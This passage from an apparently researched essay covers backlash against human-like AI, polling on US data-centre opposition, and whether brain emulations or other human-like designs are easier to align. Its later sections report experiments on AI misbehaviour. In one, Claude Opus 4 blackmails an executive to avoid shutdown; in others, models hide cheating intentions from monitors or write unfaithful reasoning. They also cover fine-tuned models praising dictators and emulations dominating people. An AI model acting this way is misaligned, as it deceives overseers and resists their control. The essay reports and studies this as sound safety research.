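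Some people in the industry also want less human-like AI. In August 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who led Microsoft AI, published an essay against building AI that seems conscious. He thought developers could create such a system within two or three years by combining fluent language, long memory, an empathetic personality and claims about its own experience. He saw no evidence that today's systems are conscious, but he feared that people would believe they were, become attached to them, and campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He wanted companies to build assistants that never claim to suffer or to want a life of their own.

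Suleyman takes the human-like surface more seriously than most of the laws do, but his concern was that people would sympathise too much with machines, not that the machines were disgusting. He still favoured warm and supportive AI companions. Two months after his essay, Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant an optional animated character called Mico, which changes expression as the user talks, so a company can evidently oppose seeming consciousness and still give its AI a face.

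Other companies have removed human-like features, at least for some users. Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025, after lawsuits from parents. In China, shortly before the Measures took effect, the makers of the popular chatbot apps Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced that they were suspending the apps' AI agent features, according to Xinhua. An "agent" in these apps is often a persona that users create to talk to. Xinhua gives no reason for the suspensions, but the timing suggests that the new rules played a part. The underlying models stayed in use.

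Customers have sometimes pushed for more human-like chatbots instead. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was colder. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and then made GPT-5 friendlier. The users who complained may not have been typical, since Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky had found that people often preferred less human-like replies.

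### Who wants a human-like chatbot

The best recent figures on demand come from an Elon University survey, reported in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026). In May 2026, the pollster YouGov screened about 4,000 American adults who use the internet and classified 27 percent as using AI for emotional or social purposes. The share was 36 percent among adults under 30 and 14 percent among those 65 or over. The full set of questions went to 1,000 of the people who use AI for these purposes.

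The category is broad. Two-thirds of the 1,000 respondents had used AI for entertainment in the past six months, 32 percent to discuss feelings, 20 percent because of loneliness and 9 percent for romantic chat. Asked to describe their relationship with AI, 45 percent called it just a tool, like a search engine or a calculator. Another 38 percent called it mostly a tool they sometimes had friendly conversations with, and 17 percent said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. The group they represent makes up 27 percent of internet-using adults, so about 5 percent of internet-using adults see AI as something like a friend and about 2 percent use it for romantic chat.

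The full survey includes only people who already use AI in this way, so it can't show how many Americans condemn it. The other 73 percent include people who find AI friendship repellent, have never thought about it or don't use chatbots at all. The survey does show that human-like services have many users who would notice losing them. Brain emulation has no users to defend it, and computers made of neurons have very few.

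Most of these users don't go to a dedicated companion service. When asked which chatbot they used most, 54 percent named ChatGPT, 27 percent Google's Gemini and only 1 percent Character.AI. More than half had not customised their chatbot at all. Someone who lost access to a companion app could therefore have much the same conversations with a general assistant.

### Changing the persona without changing the model

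A company can meet most of these rules without building a different kind of AI. It can add timers, age checks and links to crisis services, and rewrite the standing instructions that set the model's character. If the model still flirts, engineers can train it further to stop, which changes some of its internal settings but not its basic design.

Under one proposal in China, a company might avoid regulation with a small change. Singer and Sheehan describe three criteria that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing suggested for deciding when a conversation counts as emotional interaction: the system can actively recognise emotions, it uses the results in its replies, and it answers in a structured, empathetic style. A conversation that met any two would fall under the rules. If a company switched off emotion recognition, its chatbot would fail the first two criteria, so it could keep its empathetic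 style and still fall outside the rules. But language models can detect sadness without a separate component for it, so regulators would have to decide what counts as switching emotion recognition off.

Chen Liang, a law school dean quoted by Xinhua, expects the Chinese Measures to shift resources from products that maximise users' immersion to "socially valuable applications". If he is right, less human-like products will replace some of the more human-like ones. But an engineer who leaves a companion app to build a customer service bot will probably work with the same sort of language model. Neither product copies a brain or contains human cells, so the shift changes what the public sees more than how the system works internally.

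To have a larger effect, a rule would have to change how developers train models. China's draft came closest, because it would have required companies to get each user's separate consent before training on their conversations. Singer and Sheehan said this could hurt the country's competitiveness in AI and expected the regulator to soften it. The final Measures require separate consent only for sensitive personal information. Even the draft would have limited training data without pushing developers toward a different architecture.

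## Opposition to data centres

Data centres drew the most visible resistance to AI in the United States in 2026. While legislators wrote rules for chatbots that act like people, many of their voters fought the data centres that run those chatbots. A data centre for AI is a warehouse full of processors, surrounded by cooling equipment and power lines, and looks nothing like a person. The opposition is therefore evidence against the idea that people object to AI mainly because it resembles them.

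### From welcome to opposition in a year

Public opinion has turned against local data centres since early 2025. According to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, 51 percent of voters supported building them locally in March 2025 and 26 percent opposed it. Opposition had reached 52 percent by December and 65 percent by April 2026, when support was about 25 percent. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 49 percent of adults opposed new data centres in their area in February and March 2026, and 61 percent in June and July. The 12-point rise was the largest shift on any AI question in Annenberg's surveys.

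In Gallup polling, more Americans oppose a local AI data centre than a local nuclear power plant. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports the results of a March 2026 question about building a data centre locally, which used the same wording as Gallup's long-running question about nuclear plants. Seventy-one percent opposed the data centre, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed, while 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001.

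Other pollsters have found less opposition. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports 46 percent opposed and 26 percent in favour, though data centres still had the least support of ten kinds of local development. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* cites YouGov polling for The Economist in which 60 percent were opposed and 24 percent in favour. Much of the difference probably comes from how many people stayed neutral. A quarter of Annenberg's respondents did, and hardly any of Gallup's. Among people who took a side, opponents made up 64 percent in the ITIF poll, 71 percent in YouGov's, just under three-quarters in Gallup's and 81 percent in Annenberg's.

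### Pauses, bans and ballots

The 2023 AIMS survey included a question about a hypothetical ban on large data centres. In 2026, governments began to restrict them. On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium, a pause of up to one year. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* explains that it generally applies to facilities that draw 50 megawatts or more. The state legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a threshold of 20 megawatts, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*.

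New York risked fairly little with this pause because its data centre industry was small. According to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*, New York and New Jersey together had 657 megawatts of data centres operating at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia. But developers planned to build much more in New York. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), requests for nearly 12,000 megawatts were waiting for a grid connection in May.

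Texas began auditing its queue for grid connections on 3 August and froze environmental permits for data centres on 21 September. Oregon stopped issuing air and water permits for data centres on 9 October and will not resume until July 2027. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) describes both freezes and calls a prolonged one in Texas the biggest single risk to data centre construction in the United States.

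Cities and counties have acted faster than the states to restrict data centres. Interconnected's *Fear of AI Bubble Could Pop the Bubble*, an investor's newsletter, counted 55 active local moratoriums in April and 183 in August, and another count passed 300 by October. Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) reports that most are pauses to give officials time to write standards. Some places acted before receiving a proposal. Independence County in Arkansas, for example, banned data centres until 2031 over concerns about its water supply, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

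Votes have been even more one-sided than the polls. According to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, voters chose tighter control in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres decided by early November. Six of the 47 were decided earlier in the year and 41 on 3 November. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that in November voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments.

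The 46-to-1 tally exaggerates how united the country is. Twenty-one of the 40 restrictive results in November came from Ohio, and nine of the 40 were on non-binding questions. Opponents are also most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where they are already well organised. Still, someone who votes for a ban gives up any tax revenue and construction work the project would have brought, so these votes are better evidence of commitment than poll responses.

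### How much construction has stopped

Estimates of the damage range from trivial to enormous, mainly because the people who produce them count different things.

| Producer | Period | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Second quarter of 2026 | 45 projects worth $68 billion | Projects that local opposition blocked or delayed |
| Relae | Third quarter of 2026 | 16 projects worth $64 billion | Projects cancelled after community opposition |
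| SemiAnalysis | October 2026 | Three projects, about 2.3 of 21 gigawatts | Capacity in moratorium areas that will probably be late, leaving out the Texas freeze |

Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and sells its full reports. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the 45 projects were more than half of the large developments the group began tracking that quarter. The group had counted 75 contested projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter.

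*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) summarises coverage of Relae's figure in the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 cancelled projects and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae had counted seven cancellations in the same quarter a year earlier.

Data Center Watch includes delayed projects, while Relae counts only those that ended. Relae's projects were also much larger, averaging $4 billion each compared with $1.5 billion for Data Center Watch's. The drop from $68 billion to $64 billion therefore doesn't show that opposition eased over the summer.

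Both totals use the planned price of the projects, many of which would never have been built anyway. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that most cancelled projects had no equipment on order and no grid connection. By April, developers and other large users had asked the Texas grid operator for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the article, considers 311 of those gigawatts imaginary.

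The "half" in the article's title comes from a different dispute. Sightline Climate, another firm that tracks data centres, estimated that only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts due in the United States in 2026 were under construction. Bloomberg used this to illustrate a shortage of electrical equipment, and other outlets turned it into the claim that half of all data centres faced delay or cancellation. But according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), Sightline's database contained only nine cancelled projects in February. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late.

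SemiAnalysis made its own estimate by checking projects one at a time. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* explains that moratoriums tend not to affect a project's site, permit or timeline. A six-month pause on building permits makes no difference to a developer who already has a permit or won't need one for a year. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. Even if all 2.3 gigawatts of delayed capacity had been due that year, the delays would reduce that total by only about 6 percent.

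That figure understates total opposition because it covers only local moratoriums. A campus that Oracle and STACK Infrastructure planned in New Mexico faced no moratorium, but SemiAnalysis has moved its forecast for the opening back to 2029. The developers wanted to run the campus on gas from a new pipeline. State regulators received about 7,155 comments on the gas turbines and ordered a public hearing, and Oracle replaced the turbines with fuel cells in its plans. The fuel cells also need gas, and the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that organised opposition slowed every step, but a developer with a simpler power supply might have avoided most of the trouble.

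The larger effects would come in 2028. SemiAnalysis expects 62.2 gigawatts of new American capacity that year, most of it not yet under construction and close to 30 percent of it in Texas. The Texas grid operator aims to file its audit on 10 December, after which the state could start issuing permits again. Barkin and colleagues estimate that the freeze would last about eight months if the state waits until the next legislative session ends in May.

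SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest, since it sells its forecasts to technology companies and investors. Other analysts are less optimistic about construction, but not mainly because of protesters. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) considers ageing power grids and slow connections a far greater risk. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) mentions that the investor Brad Gerstner guessed the industry would build about 25 gigawatts in 2027, when SemiAnalysis was forecasting 43. That gap is about eight times the delay that SemiAnalysis attributes to local moratoriums.

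Public opposition has probably delayed a few percent of the data centre capacity due in 2027, and could delay a much larger share in 2028. Computers made of human neurons face no restrictions of their own, but there are hardly any of them, and nobody has proposed housing them in facilities as large as the data centres that residents oppose.

### Bad neighbours or a bad technology

Much of this opposition may not be moral backlash. A resident who expects a higher electricity bill need not think there is anything wrong with AI, and might also object to an aluminium smelter. When Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the resources that data centres use, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent who mentioned energy. About one in five mentioned traffic, land and other aspects of local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as utility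 bills. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise, and fewer mentioned AI itself.

Officials give similar reasons. Hochul cited grid reliability and capacity, utility costs, water and the environment. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Boise's mayor announced a moratorium three days after the November election, although the city had no applications for very large data centres. The city's statement listed electricity, water, land, noise, heat and emissions. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects the ballot results to Black environmental organisers' years-long fight over pollution and utility costs.

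The alternative explanation is that many people object to AI on moral grounds and have found something they can block. The public can't vote on whether a company trains a more powerful model, but a town can refuse to rezone land for a data centre. Opponents who want to win will then talk about wells and noise limits, because a planning board can act on those but not on the view that AI is evil. What people say at hearings, or even to Gallup, may therefore understate how much they dislike the technology.

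Some evidence fits this explanation. One petition against a project in Tennessee collected more than 500,000 signatures in a quarter, and many of the signatories almost certainly did not live near the site. The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026) reports a YouGov poll from 29 May to 1 June in which 48 percent called new data centres bad for the country and 22 percent called them good. Worry about energy also explains less of the opposition than one might expect. Gallup found that 65 percent of people who were not worried about the availability and cost of energy still opposed a local data centre, compared with 73 percent of those who were worried. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a local ban fell by 19 points when the alternative included rules for AI, which suggests that some supporters mainly wanted control over the technology.

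Annenberg's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that people oppose data centres because they condemn AI. While opposition to local data centres rose 12 points, the share of Americans who expected AI to harm the country went from 42 to 39 percent, not a significant change. Among people who never use AI, 54 percent expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. If people opposed data centres because of those views, non-users should also have been far more opposed than heavy users, but the shares were close, at 64 and 60 percent.

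Change Research tested this more directly by asking two versions of its questions, only one of which mentioned AI. Opposition to data centres in the country as a whole was 55 percent when the question mentioned AI and 51 percent when it didn't, and at the local level the wording made almost no difference. The test is weak, since most people probably already know that data centres are used for AI. But together with Annenberg's figures, it suggests that material interests account for most of the opposition, and that moral objections add some support from people who live too far away to be directly affected.

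Gallup's comparison with nuclear power makes sense on this reading. A nuclear plant frightens people but supplies electricity and permanent jobs, whereas a data centre consumes electricity and mostly benefits people who live elsewhere. GM crops had the same political weakness in Europe. Developers seem to see the problem this way too. Some now offer credits on household electricity bills, and Amazon and Google have begun to drop the secrecy agreements that angered residents. These concessions might satisfy residents who have a grievance about a data centre, but they wouldn't satisfy people who think AI is morally wrong.

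If people oppose data centres mostly over material concerns such as bills and water, their opposition is weak evidence about revulsion, and they may still find human-like technology more disgusting than alien-seeming technology. But disgust would then matter less to whether a technology is slowed, because material concerns can slow it even if nobody finds it disgusting.

If the moral explanation is instead largely right, the objectors might still have human-like AI in mind. Annenberg's respondents expected AI to do particular harm to privacy, jobs and children's safety online, and companion chatbots have caused much of the recent alarm about children's safety. A parent who is horrified by artificial girlfriends might vote against a data centre because a town has no more direct way to restrict chatbots. That would be consistent with the idea that resemblance to people provokes the anger, but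 it would not support the prediction that effort will move to less human-like designs, because the same processors run companion characters and invoice software, and blocking a data centre slows both.

### Computers that use less power

Opposition to data centres could help one human-like technology. Cortical Labs promotes its neuron-based computers partly as a way to save electricity. Each uses 25 watts, so an operator could run two million of them before reaching New York's 50-megawatt threshold, not counting cooling. If anger at power use kept growing, an investor might back living neurons because the public had turned against the alien-seeming alternative, which would be the opposite of the feared effect.

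This is unlikely, because a machine that plays Doom like a beginner can't replace a rack of processors that serves a language model. A building full of neurons might not escape local opposition either. A complete ban on data centres could cover it, and residents who learned what was inside might find a new reason to object. A developer who can't get a permit in New York is much more likely to install the same processors in another state than to switch to neurons.

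## Are human-like systems easier to align?

If a backlash did drive money and researchers away from human-like AI, it would be dangerous only if they moved to designs that were harder to align. There is a serious argument that whole brain emulations would be easier to align than those designs, because a faithful copy of a decent person should already have decent motives. The argument is weaker for other kinds of human-like AI, and it hardly applies to computers made of neurons.

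### Why a copied person might be safe

Engineers who build an AI from scratch have to give it goals, and nobody knows how to define fairness or happiness precisely enough for a machine to pursue them. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that brain emulation avoids this problem because an accurate copy of a compassionate person's brain should be compassionate too, even if nobody understands how a brain produces compassion.

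People also have long practice in judging one another, so psychologists and psychiatrists could look for antisocial tendencies in an emulation with much the same methods they use on patients. Eth added that small copying errors might do little harm, since brains tolerate small disturbances. A bad emulation might also be easier to stop, because the first ones would be about as clever as people, and the brain's messy structure would make them hard to improve quickly. He pointed out that the world already had seven billion minds of that ability and none had taken over.

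Eth argues that resemblance to the brain affects AI safety in two opposite ways. Brains are messy, so a more brain-like AI is harder to align with whatever goals its makers choose. But a nearly complete copy of a brain, and only a nearly complete one, would bring human values with it. Eth therefore expects safety to follow a J-shaped curve, falling as designers borrow more from the brain, then rising above its starting point as they approach a full emulation. He bases this curve on reasoning rather than data. If he is right, the effect of a backlash depends on whether the researchers it displaced were close to a faithful copy or only borrowing ideas.

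Supporters of emulation also hope that digital people would help control other AI. A human reviewer who needs ten minutes to check a decision can't keep up with a system that makes thousands of decisions a day. An emulation that thought 1,000 times as fast, a speed that the economist Robin Hanson considered plausible, would need 0.6 seconds. Emulations could also supply far more of the human feedback that developers use to train AI. Digital people would also have a strong interest in policing large computers, since criminals could use those computers to copy or enslave them.

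### What could go wrong with a copied person

Human motives include ambition and spite as well as compassion, and people who want power often hide it. Nobody has taken over the world, partly because everyone sleeps, grows old and needs other people's cooperation. An emulation could escape these limits by running very fast and replacing its human colleagues with copies of itself. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop at which Randal Koene, founder of the emulation group Carboncopies, raised the possibility that a single bad actor would upload himself and dominate everyone else.

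Even a well-meaning person might change after being emulated. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true emulation would be mostly aligned, but warns that it would be both very powerful and disconnected from humanity. No psychologist has studied anyone in that position. The panel that chose the volunteer would have to hope that someone who behaved well in ordinary life would still behave well as an emulation. Developers face much the same problem with conventional AI.

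Copying would also make screening mistakes more dangerous. Suppose one in every 100 people a panel approves is bad. If it approves 1,000 different people, about ten will be bad, and the other 990 or so can notice and resist them. If it approves one person and makes 1,000 copies, there is a 1 percent chance that all of them are bad. The average number of bad emulations is still ten, but if the copies are bad, there are no good ones to resist them.

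The people who choose whom to copy might select for profit rather than kindness. Eth expected public debate to favour unusually ethical volunteers, at least at first. But in Hanson's forecast of an economy run by emulations, businesses copy whoever works most profitably. Hanson expected these workers to be more patient, rational and law-abiding than most people, which would help with alignment. He also expected fiercer competition, which could lead firms to skip safeguards.

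Owners could then edit the copies. At the Carboncopies workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on AI risk, suggested that there might be an uncanny valley of highly capable emulations that aren't quite human. He wondered whether giving up part of an emulation's humanity might bring some other advantage. If a firm could get more work out of an emulation by removing its boredom or one of its scruples, competitors would feel pressure to do the same.

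An emulation might not be fully human. Researchers who lacked data about part of the brain could train a machine learning system to fill the gap. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a patched emulation that behaves just like a person for 30 seconds, then slowly diverges as learning methods that no human brain uses take over. A short psychiatric interview might miss this divergence. Developers can also measure how useful a patch makes the system much more easily than how human it makes it.

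The safety of a sound copy of a good person also depends on the security of the computer that runs it. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the risk depends largely on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their processing time from theft, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if thieves can easily take it. For example, a government that stole a copy of a weapons engineer could run thousands of them, threaten them, and edit the ones that refused to work.

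Eckersley and Sandberg also thought that publishing methods openly would make emulation safer if computers can be secure, and more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favoured open research and free software. They thought emulation would be safer if it arrived while processors were still slow, because its effects would be more gradual. With less confidence, they suggested scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, so that the world would start with a larger population of emulations. Emulating many different people would also reduce the danger of relying on one bad choice of whom to emulate.

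Supporters have a good reply to most of these objections. A conventional AI can also be fast, easy to copy and vulnerable to theft, and it may have no compassion to start with. The dangers of emulation are extreme versions of crime, corruption and mental illness, which societies have some experience in handling. This reply is persuasive for a faithful, unedited copy of a well-chosen person, which would probably be easier to trust than an equally capable AI built from scratch. But competition would give the copy's owners reasons to edit or replace it. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, described emulation as "not a stable resting point", though perhaps a useful step towards safe AI.

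### Why human neurons do not help

This argument barely applies to computers made of human neurons, because using human cells doesn't give a system human values. A person's values depend on how the whole brain develops and on what the person learns from other people, and neurons in a dish go through neither process. Even a newborn baby, who has a complete human brain, must learn most of what we call morality.

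Kagan and colleagues had to supply the feedback that taught their neural cultures to play Pong. Anyone trying to align a larger culture would also have to choose the feedback carefully and hope that the resulting behaviour carried over to new situations, as developers do with conventional AI.

Alignment might even be harder with living cells. A living culture keeps changing and nobody can copy it exactly for testing, whereas an engineer can save a language model, test it, and return to the same version. Electrodes also record only part of a culture's activity, while engineers can read every number inside a model, even if they don't understand what the numbers mean.

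Biological computing could also pose a worse moral problem than software. According to *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who won the 2025 Berggruen Prize for an essay on AI consciousness, argues that consciousness is a property of living systems and not of computation. If he is right, a dish of neurons is a more plausible candidate for suffering than any program. Slowing biological computing would then prevent a possible harm without making alignment much harder.

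### Human-like reasoning without a human mind

The London start-up Conjecture tried to make AI reason like a human without copying a brain. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed systems that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Such a system would work through a problem in steps a person could follow. Developers could build each step from a neural network or ordinary code, as long as it did what the matching human step would do and had no hidden side effects. They would also track every part that nobody understood, which the company called "Magic", and use as little of it as possible.

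Conjecture wanted human-like systems because people know roughly what humans can do and how they fail. It didn't assume that people are naturally aligned. Laws and workplaces rely on human limits. An employer can delegate a task to an assistant partly because no assistant can read a million documents overnight or invent a new kind of weapon in a morning. Conjecture's test of the design was whether a manager could replace the people in an organisation with these systems without drastically changing how the organisation behaves. The company admitted that a malicious or careless user could still cause a disaster.

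Conjecture's plan relies on human likeness for almost the opposite reason from whole brain emulation. People would trust an emulation because they trusted the person it came from, even though its workings remained obscure. Conjecture wanted a system whose workings engineers could understand, and it expected to leave out most human emotions, values and desires. It would presumably leave out compassion, which much of Eth's argument depends on.

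By February 2024, the company had about 20 staff and was "all in" on the idea, according to *2 Years*, by its chief executive, Leahy (2024). Its engineers were combining language models with ordinary software, breaking each task into small operations that the system was supposed to perform perfectly. Leahy accepted that the result might write worse poetry than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. But it would do ten simple tasks in order every time, which he thought businesses wanted.

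By the end of that year, the plan had become a general approach to engineering. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) wanted developers to treat AI as software for carrying out written instructions like those a manager might give an intern. They compared AI unfavourably with a tangled Oracle database, whose engineers had to run millions of tests after changing a single line. Those engineers could at least test individual parts of the code, which nobody knew how to do with a neural network.

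In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing down, and he joined ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Conjecture had deliberately published few technical details, so outsiders can't tell whether Cognitive Emulation would have worked for anything as general as human thought. Start-ups also close for many reasons unrelated to their ideas.

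However, Conjecture's original proposal conceded that its route to AGI would be slower, and compared it with the history of computer chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, needed a lot of specialised human work. AlphaZero, which taught itself by playing, was simpler in some ways and far stronger. AI that reasons in human-like steps could lose to less understandable AI in the same way, even without a moral backlash, because customers buy whatever works best.

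### An AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and his co-authors propose making AI safer by making it less like a person. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns against AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own to achieve goals. In experiments, such agents have sometimes deceived people or tried to preserve themselves when nobody asked them to. The proposed alternative, Scientist AI, would explain the world without trying to change it.

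Scientist AI would have two main parts, one that generates theories to explain the data and one that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty, so when several theories fitted the data, the system would give each a probability instead of confidently choosing one. Scientist AI should have a human scientist's understanding without the desire for recognition, money or a long life.

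People could easily turn such a system back into an agent. A user could ask which action would most likely make a company richer, take that action, report the result and ask again. A short program could automate this. Agents are also convenient, since most customers would rather have software book a flight than accurately forecast what would happen if they booked one themselves.

Bengio and his co-authors partly answer this objection in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, where they suggest that Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for agents that other people build anyway. It could estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and the operator could block any action whose probability exceeded a chosen limit. This would help only if the estimates were good and operators accepted the delays, but it wouldn't require everybody to give up agents.

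If Scientist AI worked, it would show that less human-like AI isn't always harder to align. A backlash that moved money into such systems could make the world safer. But investors leaving a human-like technology would probably look for profit, and commercial agents would be an obvious choice. These agents needn't resemble people in structure or material, and they have the independence that worries Bengio.

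### What language models show

Researchers can already test some of these ideas on language models, which can imitate nearly any kind of character found in human writing. Developers train them to play one such character, the helpful assistant, and recent experiments suggest that this character considerably influences how the models behave.

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security flaws without warning them. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model praised dictators, gave dangerous advice and said that AI should enslave humans. It gave answers like these about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

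The same flawed code had no such effect when the users in the examples asked for it to teach a security class, so the code alone can't explain the change. The model seems to have learned what sort of character would secretly sabotage a customer, and then played that character elsewhere. OpenAI researchers later found supporting evidence inside a model, where a pattern of internal activity was strongest in text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made bad answers more common, and weakening it made them rarer.

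Developers can also use the effect to improve a model. The OpenAI team largely reversed the damage by training on a few hundred good examples. In early 2026, other researchers added invented documents about AI systems to the text from which small models first learned language. When the documents described AI that behaved well, the share of misaligned answers on a test fell from 45 to 9 percent. Documents about badly behaved AI made the results worse. So the characters available to a model depend partly on the stories people tell about AI.

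Giving an AI a human-like character can also give it human vices. In a test that Anthropic published in June 2025, models managed email for an invented company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of trials. The researchers designed the test to leave few other options, so this figure doesn't predict behaviour in ordinary offices. But blackmail is a very human response, with many examples in human writing.

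These experiments give mixed support to the idea that human-like AI is easier to align. Developers benefit when a model groups its behaviour into recognisable characters, because they can describe a good one and reinforce it. But a human programmer would not start admiring dictators after writing careless code for a month. The models use human ideas about character but don't change the way people do. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* points out that imitating people fairly well is much easier than building something that generalises as they do.

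The same gap affects models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, because this reasoning can look human without reliably showing how the model reached its answer. Overseers can read it much as Conjecture wanted engineers to follow human-like steps. In 2025, OpenAI researchers caught models cheating on programming tasks by reading their written plans to cheat. But when the researchers penalised such thoughts during training, a model learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. Anthropic researchers gave models hints to the answers of test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time.

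A company that removes a chatbot's persona in response to a backlash might therefore change the chatbot's alignment as well as its tone. The effect would depend on the character that replaced it. A terse office assistant can be as honest as an affectionate companion, and it may be less likely to flatter the user.

### Why alignment may be harder to justify

Even if a human-like system is easier to align, its makers may have less right to use the usual methods. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that many ways of making AI safe would seriously wrong the system if it had interests of its own. They think a system should be given moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it merits it.

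Their main example is Emma, an emulation built by the fictional company OpenMind. Emma combines the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, and at first her mind barely works. Engineers adjust her over millions of years of experience, which pass quickly on fast computers, until she can think coherently. They make her believe that she has escaped, watch what she does, erase her memory and change whatever they dislike. They produce fear whenever she has an unwanted thought. For office work, they repeatedly reset her to a state in which she thinks she has just returned from a pleasant holiday.

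Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs in this story, and six of them correspond closely to ordinary safety methods.

| Safety method | Purpose | The wrong, if the system has interests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests disguised as real use | To see how it behaves when it thinks it is free | Deception |
| Monitoring its thoughts and actions | To detect dangerous plans | Surveillance |
| Changing its goals and beliefs | To remove unwanted motives | Brainwashing |
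| Running it in a sealed environment | To prevent escape | Confinement |
| Limiting its abilities | To keep it controllable | Stunting |
| Deleting versions that fail | To keep only safe ones | Destruction |

The other four wrongs are creating Emma for the company's own purposes, making her suffer, using her labour without fair terms, and denying her any say in the rules she lives under. A company would have to avoid or justify each of the ten wrongs, though Bradley and Saad don't claim that every emulation would suffer all of them or that ethical alignment is impossible.

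Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind couldn't justify its treatment of Emma by compensating her with pleasure. They cite the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who notes that he couldn't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he had once supported her pay rise. Compensation also can't help the versions of Emma that the company has already deleted. Asking for her consent doesn't solve the problem either, because the engineers shape her mind before she can agree to anything, and their tests work only if she doesn't know the truth.

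The company might also say that a less scrupulous competitor would treat emulations worse. Bradley and Saad call this reasoning self-fulfilling because it creates the race that each company uses as its excuse. A stronger defence is that a misaligned Emma could kill or disempower a great many people. Bradley and Saad agree that there are strong moral reasons to align such a system once it exists, so they conclude that companies should delay creating one.

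The argument holds even if we are unsure that Emma is conscious. Copies of her go through about 10 billion years of experience in testing before her general release. Even a 1 percent chance that she had interests like a human's would make the expected total 100 million years of mistreated life, or 1.25 million lifetimes of 80 years. People who object to multiplying small probabilities by huge numbers may not accept this calculation as a guide to action, but regulators wouldn't let an airline expose its passengers to a 1 percent chance of serious harm without a very good reason.

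Emma may also be an unfairly difficult case. A faithful copy of one healthy volunteer would not need millions of years of repair, and the volunteer could agree to some tests before the scan. If the copy started with good motives, engineers would have less reason to rewrite them. Human likeness could then reduce the conflict between safety and ethical treatment. But engineers would still need to check for damage and deception, and it isn't clear that a person can consent on behalf of a copy who may later object.

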